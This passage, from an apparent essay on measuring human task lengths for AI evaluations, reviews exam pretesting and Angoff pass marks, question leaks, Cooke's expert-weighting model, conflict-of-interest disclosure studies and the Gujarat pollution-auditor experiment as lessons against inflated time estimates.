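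Software finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (b) that make the observed answers most likely. Suppose 60% of a strong group, whose members all have an ability of 1, answer a new question correctly. Its difficulty is then about 0.6, and only 36% of a group with an ability of 0 would get it right. The calculation doesn't use the writer's opinion, so a writer who wanted the question to have a high difficulty rating would have to make it harder for candidates.

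### Setting a pass mark by judgment

Candidates' answers show how hard a question is, but not how much a doctor needs to know. Many exam boards settle that with the *Angoff method*. Judges imagine a borderline candidate, one with just enough skill to pass, and estimate the percentage of such candidates who would answer each question correctly. Adding up a judge's estimates gives that judge's pass mark, and the average across judges is the panel's recommendation. Here is an invented example with three judges and four questions:

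| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Question 2 | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Question 3 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Question 4 | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Judge's pass mark | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The average is 2.43 marks out of four, or 61%.

Judges may have a stake in the result. A practising doctor might prefer a high pass mark to keep out competitors, and a medical school teacher might prefer a low one to let more students through. If Judge B wanted a stricter exam and added ten points to every estimate, the pass mark would rise from 61% to 64%. On a panel of ten, the same judge would raise it by only one point. But if every judge added ten points, the pass mark would rise by ten points regardless of the panel's size.

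US professional standards for testing call for evidence as well as judgment. *Module 22 Standard Setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) quotes an older edition, under which testing organisations should document how they chose a pass mark and, where feasible, base it on sound data relating test performance to relevant criteria, such as later job performance.

### How well judges predict difficulty

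Knowing the candidates personally doesn't make people accurate judges of difficulty. In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers' predictions were more accurate for their students as a whole than for the borderline students, whose performance judges have to estimate in the Angoff method, but neither set of predictions was very accurate.

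In *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, Novaković (2008) tested how discussion and performance data affect judges' estimates. Seven experts first judged two short tests for fitness instructors at home. They then discussed one test, and discussed the other with figures showing how many candidates had answered each question correctly.

| | Test 1, discussion only | Test 2, discussion and data |
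|---|---|---|
| Correlation with actual difficulty, before | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with actual difficulty, after | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Panel's pass mark, before | 21 of 27 | 20 of 28 |
| Panel's pass mark, after | 21 of 27 | 19 of 28 |
| Pass mark based on earlier candidates | 18 | 18 |

Discussion alone didn't help the judges, who were too optimistic about borderline candidates on both tests. Their error may have been smaller than it appears, because Novaković identified borderline candidates as those who scored close to 18, and 18 may have been too lenient. The tests were also so short that chance could explain the gap between the correlations before either meeting, 0.23 and 0.60.

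Judges can agree on how hard an item is and still be wrong. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites earlier research in which discussion brought judges' estimates closer together but no closer to the candidates' actual results. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, eight judges' estimates of borderline students' chances of answering correctly differed from an item response model's by an average of 14 percentage points.

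Judges change their estimates when they see performance data, but they don't seem to check whether the data make sense. In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) ran two studies with a medical licensing exam, giving judges accurate results for some questions and altered results for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases. The rise from 0.60 to 0.79 in Novaković's study may therefore show only that the judges moved towards the figures they were given.

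Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, examined 18 panels of judges across three medical licensing exams. Every panel's pass mark changed significantly after the judges saw examinee performance data, and for most panels the change meaningfully affected the failure rate.

MRCP(UK), a British exam for hospital doctors, replaced its judges' pass marks with statistical equating, which uses candidates' answers to adjust for differences in difficulty between exams. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* cites studies suggesting that, without performance data, Angoff judgments of difficulty are close to random. It also found that the equated pass mark had higher predictive validity than the judges' one.

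Most of the correlations in these studies are well above zero, so "close to random" is too harsh as a general verdict. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, September 2026) reported a correlation of 0.44 between the average estimates of ten medical school teachers and the results of 73 students on 120 questions. The strictest teacher would have set the pass mark at 81% and the most lenient at 59%, but averaging limited each teacher's influence. Leaving out the strictest would have lowered the pass mark only from 69.1% to 67.8%.

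Kassab and colleagues also gave the task to five AI models, whose average estimates correlated at 0.55 with the students' results and led to the same pass rate. The models agreed with each other more than the teachers did. That could come from better judgment, or from similar training that leads them to make the same mistakes.

Judges' own knowledge can also bias their estimates. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before rating them, and the judges expected borderline candidates to do worse on the questions the judges themselves had got wrong. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) found that unfamiliar material may seem harder than it is, which can make the pass mark too low. A METR researcher estimating the length of a task that nobody has completed may overestimate the hours for the same reason. Task writers know the solution and may underestimate them, which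 would partly offset the effect of a financial reward for high estimates.

### Who may write questions and who may judge them

The most obvious conflict of interest for a question writer is a second job preparing candidates for the exam. NBME bars its writers from working for test-preparation companies or otherwise helping people prepare for its exams outside accredited medical schools. Writers also fill in a disclosure form. If NBME staff see a possible conflict, they consider the person's other work, how much influence the person has there, and what they would do for NBME.

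NBME applies similar rules to the teachers who help set grading guidelines for the subject exams it supplies to medical schools. Under NBME's *Subject Exam Reviewer Non-Disclosure Statement*, they must keep the questions secret and can't copy them or reconstruct them from memory. They can't take part if they teach a paid review course or plan to do so within three years. Candidates for a US medical licence and people who write exam-preparation books are also ineligible.

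The exception for medical schools leaves a conflict in place. A professor can write questions for an exam that their own students will take, and both professor and school look better if those students do well. NBME could hardly exclude medical school teachers, because it would lose many of the people who know the subject best. Instead, it relies on confidentiality and on having many writers who each supply only a small part of the exam.

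The USMLE also separates writing questions from recommending a pass mark. The panels that recommended a pass mark for one part of the exam in spring 2025 consisted of doctors and educators "unaffiliated with the USMLE", according to USMLE (2025). Panel members serve once, for two days, so they have little reason to please the organisers in the hope of being invited back. The separation wasn't complete in 2009, when the committees that decided the pass mark also supervised question writing. But they had other evidence, including surveys of licensing boards, teachers and candidates about acceptable failure rates.

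The studies of Angoff judges measured the judges' accuracy but didn't test whether their interests affected their estimates, so they don't show whether these rules prevent bias.

### The questions that leaked from memory

The rules for writers and judges can't stop candidates from passing on what they have seen. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2010), which certifies specialists, a New Jersey course called Arora Board Review encouraged doctors to send in questions from memory straight after their exam, and gave its students questions that earlier candidates had supplied. Its operators repeatedly told students that the questions were real.

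ABIM sued the course in January 2010, as it announced in *American Board of Internal Medicine Files Complaint Against Arora Board Review* (2010). In June it sanctioned 139 doctors for sharing or seeking questions and sued five of them. It suspended some certifications for up to five years. Every candidate had signed a pledge not to disclose the questions.

ABIM and the course settled within days. A court permanently banned the course from collecting or selling ABIM's questions, and the settlement barred it from ever offering live teaching again. ABIM (2010) said the damages it received were far less than the cost of replacing the questions. It had withdrawn hundreds of them, and its president said in Cantlupe's *A Shameful Silence Over Physician Exams* (2010) that a single question could take two years to develop.

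A leak like this is hard to detect from the difficulty figures. Suppose 60% of candidates can answer a question and 5% have seen it beforehand. The share of correct answers rises to 62%, which is within the normal variation for 200 candidates. But a candidate who would otherwise score 60% will score about 70% after seeing a quarter of the questions, which could easily turn a fail into a pass.

In USMLE's *A Letter to the Medical Education Community*, the heads of the two organisations behind the exam write that people are still harvesting and sharing questions. From 2028 the organisations will offer the exam on fewer days each year, so that candidates have fewer chances to pass questions on.

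AI evaluators are more exposed to leaks than exam boards, because a leaked task may end up in the training data of many AI systems, while a leaked medical question helps the few candidates who see it. The closest equivalent to NBME's ban on test-preparation work would be a rule against task writers selling training material to AI developers. Tasks could still leak in other ways, such as when someone posts a solution online.

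### What AI evaluators could borrow

Pretesting on the scale of a licensing exam would be too expensive for long AI tasks. If a multiple-choice question takes a minute, 200 candidates spend less than three and a half hours on it in total, and NBME doesn't have to pay them. For a 20-hour task, 200 people would need 4,000 hours. At METR's rate of $100 an hour, that one task would cost $400,000, more than twice what METR had spent on all its baselines by the time of its original paper.

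Much smaller trials are still worthwhile. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) found that results from fewer than ten people can track a question's true difficulty better than expert estimates do, and *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (2020) started from that finding. A rough calculation shows why so few people can be enough. If the share of correct answers averages 70% across questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the results of four random candidates would have a correlation of about 0.70 with the true shares. Two candidates would give 0.57, compared with 0.44 for the ten teachers in Kassab's study.

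Judging by METR's figures, task lengths are also more accurate when measured than when estimated. The average of four successful baselines should fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time, compared with a factor of about four for an estimate, provided that leaving out failed attempts doesn't bias the average. Four baselines of a 20-hour task would cost about $8,000 in wages if everyone finished. Running four on each of the 26 long tasks in METR's suite that have only estimates would cost at least $83,000, counting each task as eight hours, and probably far more, since many take longer and some people would fail.

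Where even this is too expensive, evaluators can show estimators reference points. Hoffman et al. (2010) gave Angoff judges a scale marked with questions of known difficulty, and their average ratings correlated with actual difficulty at 0.65 to 0.73. METR's researchers already use similar tasks with baselines as reference points, but they should avoid looking at AI results while estimating. Clauser's judges followed whatever data they saw, and an estimator who knows that AI systems fail a task may well estimate a longer time for it. Human task length would then seem to predict AI success better than it does.

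Evaluators could instead calculate difficulty from the answers of AI systems, which can attempt a task hundreds of times at little cost, but item response theory would give that difficulty on a scale with no natural unit. Adding 1 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves all the predictions unchanged. METR's time horizon formula has the same form as the Rasch model but replaces b with the logarithm of the human time, so its results are in hours. From AI answers alone, an evaluator could say that one model was better than another, but not that it could do a task that takes a person a day.

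AI answers could still help find errors in the human times. An evaluator could work out how difficulty for AI rises with length on the tasks that have baselines, then look for tasks whose estimated times are far out of line with their difficulty for AI. A person should then time those tasks, because a task can be easy for AI and still take people a long time. The method would be of little use for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes with length.

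Question-and-answer benchmarks could adopt the discrimination check with almost no extra work. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, someone should check the answer key. This wouldn't have worked for most of Humanity's Last Exam when it was new, because questions that every model fails can't separate strong models from weak ones. Human experts could have provided the comparison.

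Separating the roles would also cost little. METR could have assigned testers from a pool instead of letting its bounty's task writers choose their own, and paid the testers separately at a rate that didn't depend on the hours they reported.

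## Expert elicitation, where estimators are tested on questions with known answers

*Expert elicitation* is the practice of asking experts for a number, under formal rules, when neither data nor models can supply it. Engineers, for example, can't wait for a series of reactor accidents to learn how often a safety system fails. Risk analysts have used the method for nuclear accidents, earthquakes, volcanoes and rising sea levels. Evaluators face much the same problem when they need the length of a task that might take 20 hours and that nobody has completed.

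In one well-known method, the analyst mixes in some questions whose answers are known and gives more weight to the experts who do well on them. This can reveal an estimator whose answers are biased in one direction, whatever the reason. It works less well when the estimator can tell which questions have known answers.

### Faulty reasoning and wishful reasoning

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, separate two sources of error. A *cognitive bias* is a fault in reasoning that pulls a judgment away from the right answer. For example, anchoring keeps people too close to the first number they see, and overconfidence often leads them to give ranges that are too narrow. A *motivational bias* comes from wanting a particular outcome, as when a company underestimates a project's cost to win the contract. People may not be aware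 that they have this bias.

People's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take falls on the border between faulty reasoning and motivational bias. Psychologists often attribute it to faulty reasoning, because people imagine everything going to plan. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list optimistic estimates for software projects as a motivational bias, even where nobody gains from them. Whatever its cause, the tendency counteracts any reward for long estimates.

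Training works best on errors that people recognise once someone explains them. For example, few people still insist that two events together are more likely than one of them alone after they see the logic. Anchoring and overconfidence are harder to correct. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider every motivational bias hard to correct too. This makes sense because learning about probability doesn't stop an expert from wanting a high estimate.

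One technique analysts use against motivational bias is an imaginary bet. Suppose an expert says a task is as likely to take more than ten hours as less. The analyst asks which side the expert would bet on if the prize were the same for both. An expert who prefers "less" has set the middle value too high, and will usually agree to lower it. This can correct a bias the expert hasn't noticed, but someone who inflates an estimate on purpose can claim to have no preference.

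Analysts can also reward accuracy with a *scoring rule*, but the evidence that this works is mixed, partly because small distortions lower the score so little. On a common scale from 0 to 1, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance but reports 80% loses only 0.01 on average. By comparison, METR's bounty paid at least $300 for each extra hour it accepted. Researchers have hardly tested the other techniques.

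### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the *classical model* of expert judgment. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For the length of a task, these might be 4, 8 and 16 hours. Some of the questions are *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst already knows or will learn later.

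The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing these shares with what happened. In terms of counts, it is

T = 2 × Σ nₖ ln(nₖ / (N·pₖ))

N is the number of seed questions, nₖ is the number of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have fallen there. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The *calibration score* is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

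With 20 seed tasks, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The table shows the scores of four invented estimators.

| Estimator | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Adds 50% to every value | 2 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gives ranges that are too narrow | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Inflates heavily | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.000007 |

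T is 0.22 for the accurate estimator. It is 26.7 for the heavy inflator, mostly because eight tasks took less time than the estimator's low value, when only one should have.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an *information score*. For one question it is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the plausible range that interval k covers, and the analyst averages I over the seed questions. Suppose the plausible range for a task is 1 to 64 hours, measured in doublings. An estimator who answers 4, 8 and 16 hours scores 0.70, and one who answers 2, 8 and 32 hours scores 0.15.

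Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined panel scores best on the seed questions. If the two estimators above were equally well calibrated, the one with the narrower ranges would get 4.7 times as much weight. But if the narrow ranges produced the third row of the table and the wide ones the first row, the estimator with the wider ranges would get twice as much weight as the other. If their ranges were equally informative, the heavy inflator would get about 1/140,000 of the accurate estimator's weight, or none if the inflator's calibration fell below the cut-off.

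### What the scores would miss

Moderate padding is much harder to catch. The second row of the table shows typical counts for an estimator whose errors are as large as METR's and whose ranges are wide enough to reflect them, but who adds 50% to every value. Such an estimator would keep nearly a third of the accurate estimator's weight. Someone who raised only the middle value by 50% would typically score 0.56. An evaluator who uses the middle value as the task's length would therefore get the full exaggeration, while the estimator's score would drop only a little.

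Adding seed questions makes padding easier to detect, but only slowly. Calleo simulated experts answering 30 unrelated seed questions. Those whose values were off by half a standard deviation scored below 0.05 in 54% of cases. With errors as large as METR's, a bias of that size corresponds to overestimating by about 70%. At half that bias, an overestimate of about 30%, only 17% scored below 0.05. Padding is easier to detect in a precise estimator because the same exaggeration is larger relative to that person's normal errors.

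Cooke's model also weights experts' estimates without correcting them, so if a panel of five paid testers all triple their estimates, the combined estimate will still be about three times too long. The analyst would at least see from their low scores that something was wrong, and could then estimate each tester's average error from the seed tasks and correct for it. With 20 seed tasks and errors as large as METR's, that correction would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.6, at two standard errors.

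Seed questions can also mislead if something affects many of them at once. In three published studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, the seeds included similar quantities for several regions and periods. Calleo estimated that sets of 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though this estimate depended on assumptions about how the seeds were related. In simulations with related seeds, the standard score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if the seed tasks came from a single family or were timed by the same few baseliners.

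### Do performance weights improve predictions?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Of the 453 experts in 45 published studies that Calleo reanalysed, 75% had calibration scores below 0.05. The model usually gives nearly all the weight to one or two people.

Early tests overstated the advantage of performance weighting. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. The comparison favoured performance weights because it used the model's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights.

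A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 newer studies, using 80% of the seeds to set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Their average advantage in the combined score was 1.44 to 1, compared with 3.36 to 1 when the same seeds were used for both weighting and scoring.

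The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted panels were about three-quarters as well calibrated as the equally weighted ones, but about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke cite a separate result that is more relevant to an evaluator who mainly wants a good middle value. In that result, the performance-weighted middle value was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that performance weighting improved predictions by 43% over averaging the experts' middle values directly, while equally weighting their full distributions improved them by 29%.

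Cooke co-wrote both validation studies and has a stake in the method's success. When Lin and Cheng left out one seed question at a time in 40 older studies, they found no significant difference between performance-based and equal weights. Williams and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

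Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin then lands equally often on each side. The experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the reverse effect, so the panel always gives the missing result less than the 50% chance it would get under equal weights. The objection is sound, but the effect should be smaller when there are many seed questions and no single answer changes the weights much.

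The cut-off may do more harm than good. In Calleo's simulations with eight experts and 20 seeds, performance weights without a cut-off reduced prediction error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off, they reduced it little or not at all. For task lengths, the simpler version without a cut-off looks like the better choice.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies the method to several language models, using seed questions to decide how much to trust each one. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights helped more clearly when some were unreliable.

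### Panels that include interested experts

Organisers can exclude people with an obvious financial stake, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt assume they should. Excluding everyone with a stake in a theory is harder, because the geologist who knows a fault best may have spent years defending one account of how it moves.

One remedy is a balanced panel, with some members biased toward high estimates and others toward low ones. If one expert puts a ten-hour task at 15 hours and another puts it at 6 hours 40 minutes, the geometric mean is exactly ten. The errors cancel only if the biases are equally strong. If one person doubles the time and the other reduces it by only a fifth, the geometric mean is 26% too long. If a bounty pays everyone more for longer tasks, no member has an incentive to estimate low. Cooke's weights can also unbalance a panel by giving nearly all the weight to the member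 who happened to do better on the seed questions, the ones with known answers.

For a study of nuclear plant risks, analysts developed a procedure that lets experts learn from each other without having to agree. The experts first discuss the issue, then study it separately. They meet again to compare their approaches but not their numbers, then give their estimates individually. The analysts show everyone the results, discuss the disagreements, let people revise, and average the final answers.

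In the 1980s, two major American studies of earthquake risk reached different results, and the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) later examined why. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the committee's most important conclusion was that such differences came from procedure rather than technical matters. The committee defined the role of a *technical facilitator/integrator*, who runs the experts' discussions and combines their judgments.

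The SSHAC process also separates two jobs that an interested expert might otherwise mix. A *proponent* argues for a particular theory, while an *evaluator* has to weigh all the credible ones. Proponents can therefore contribute what they know without deciding how much weight their own theory gets. Evaluators have to document their reasons, and independent reviewers follow the work. A US Geological Survey review of completed studies (USGS, 2009) gives separate advice on choosing proponents and evaluators. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the current rules.

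A National Academies panel judged the full process so expensive that organisers would almost certainly use it only for major critical facilities. Large earthquakes are also too rare to show whether the process makes the estimates less biased. For AI tasks, an evaluator could borrow the least expensive parts of the process. The task's writer would act as a proponent, explaining what makes the task hard, and someone else would set the time estimate. That person could record a time and a reason for each step. Anyone who wanted a higher total would then have to exaggerate particular steps, which a reviewer could question.

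### When advisers disclose their interest

Disclosure is cheaper than any of these arrangements, but it can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students and six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Some students acted as estimators. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The others acted as advisers, examining the jars closely and writing a suggested value for an estimator to read.

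Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters told only some of the estimators about this. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation of the same title, gives the averages:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
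| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice itself rose by $4. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and felt freer to mislead someone who had received a warning.

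The evidence that the estimators were harmed is weaker than the evidence that the advice changed. The drop in their earnings fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value, and discounting it could make a guess worse.

A second experiment avoided that problem by using local house prices, which people judged more accurately. Compared with advisers paid for accuracy, advisers with a conflict exaggerated by about $32,000 when it was undisclosed and $51,000 when they had to disclose it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) then tested the two explanations for this behaviour. FORRT's database of replications records a direct replication by Sah in 2019 as successful. Sah again found that advice was more biased after disclosure, but found little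 or no evidence that recipients became less accurate.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They acknowledge evidence that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can limit the harm. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure could help if advisers were able to avoid the conflict. An evaluator could apply this by letting task writers choose between a flat fee and a fee based on length, and publishing each writer's choice.

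Keeping a biased number from an estimator is safer than warning about it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to push their answer up or down had no significant effect. A researcher who sees a task writer's claim that a task takes 15 hours before estimating the time will probably stay too close to that figure, even knowing how the writer is paid.

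### Using tasks that already have baselines

METR could build a seed test from the roughly 160 tasks in its current suite that have measured times. It could mix 20 of them with the 26 long tasks that have only estimates, and ask five engineers for low, middle and high time estimates for all 46. If each engineer spent ten minutes per task at $100 an hour, this would cost about $3,800. METR has compared its own past estimates with baselines, but this test would score each estimator separately.

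Few of the seeds could be long tasks, because only five tasks of eight hours or more have measured times. Someone who is good at estimating how long one-hour tasks take may be poor at estimating 20-hour ones.

The measured times can also be wrong. Because METR leaves out failed attempts, a 16-hour task may appear to take about five hours. An honest estimator who answered 16 would then appear to inflate times threefold. METR should therefore choose seed questions about tasks that nearly everyone finished.

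Estimators could also cheat if they recognised the seeds. METR has published some of its tasks, and a contractor may have built or tested others. If an estimator tripled every value, typical counts on 20 seeds would be 5, 12, 3 and 0, for a calibration score of about 0.001. If the estimator recognised half the seeds and answered those honestly, the counts would be about 3, 10, 6 and 1, and the score would rise to 0.28. Someone who recognised them all could score as well as an honest expert and still triple the times that METR needed. The false estimates would then have more influence than if there had been no test.

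METR could prevent estimators from treating the seed questions differently by choosing the seeds after the estimates are in. It would collect estimates for all 26 long tasks, then pick five at random and pay people to complete them. Four eight-hour attempts at each of the five would cost $16,000, compared with at least $83,000 for all 26. Five answers are too few to score anyone reliably, but METR could combine them with results from older seeds and repeat the draw whenever it added long tasks.

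## Audit independence rules and the pollution auditors of Gujarat

Companies pay the auditors who check their figures, which creates a conflict of interest that most expert panels avoid. The United States has tried to limit the effects with rules about auditors' fees, services and jobs. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers went further by changing who hired and paid the auditors, then measured how much more truthfully the auditors reported.

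### Rules for financial auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so it could have lost far more than the audit fee by upsetting Enron's managers. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, tightened its rule on auditor independence in 2003.

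| Rule | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| An auditor can't charge an audit client a fee that depends on a particular result | A larger fee for one answer is a reason to give that answer |
| An auditor can't sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to a company it audits | The auditor may fear losing the other work, or end up checking its own |
| The lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years | Long acquaintance makes it harder to challenge a client |
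| A firm can't audit a company if someone who oversees its financial reporting was on the firm's audit team in the past year | The hope of a job is a reason to please the client |
| A committee of the client's board hires the auditor and approves its other work in advance | Managers would otherwise choose the person who checks their accounts |

FindLaw includes the longer rotation list, the one-year gap and the advance approval among the changes of 2003. The ban on *contingent pay*, which is pay that depends on what the paid person reports finding, extends beyond the audit. Under the PCAOB's Rule 3521, one of a group of rules about tax services, an accounting firm isn't independent of an audit client if the two have a contingent fee arrangement, as Law Journal Newsletters (2005) explained when the board adopted the rule. A firm that keeps a share of the tax it saves a client would have a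 reason to accept the same tax claim when it audits the client's accounts.

Under the SEC's general standard, an auditor isn't independent if "a reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would doubt its impartiality (quoted in full in CAQ 2021, from a group that represents audit firms). The SEC therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone's judgment was swayed. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* also covers investments and jobs held by an auditor's family members.

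Auditor rotation remains controversial. In Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), Richard Hatfield, a professor at the University of Alabama, argues against making companies change audit firms as well as partners. He says a new partner needs two to three years to learn the job, and a new firm perhaps a year more. Steven Bainbridge, a law professor, replies that changing only the partner leaves the firm's relationship with the client intact. If Hatfield is right about the learning time, a partner who must leave after five years spends about half that time learning the job.

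None of these rules stops the audited company from paying for its own audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market without this arrangement, so they set one up, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

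The court added safeguards, some of them much like the American ones. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Factories that reported a price paid 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

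Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
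- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

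To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated this difference for each pollutant:

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the water results and the air results separately, then took the midpoint of the two averages. An auditor whose readings were too high as often as too low would score near zero, so the formula measures bias rather than noise.

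### What the back-checks found

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories in the old system, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
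| Difference, or false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported particle levels just under the limit at nearly three-quarters of the factories. Careless measurement can't easily explain this, because careless errors would have scattered in both directions. Auditors even overstated the pollution of some very clean factories, presumably because writing down a plausible figure was cheaper than measuring.

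The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. About 30% of factories submitted no audit report in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison. Adjusting for the missing reports reduces the improvement from 23 percentage points to 19.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose and paid them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement either. Some firms worked in both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system.

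About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were still over the limit.

Those factories were the most likely to be punished if reports were accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction is less certain because it depends partly on a few very high readings under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put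 the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300, but stress that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, flat pay and back-checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Testing every combination would have split the factories into eight groups of about 59, too small for useful estimates.

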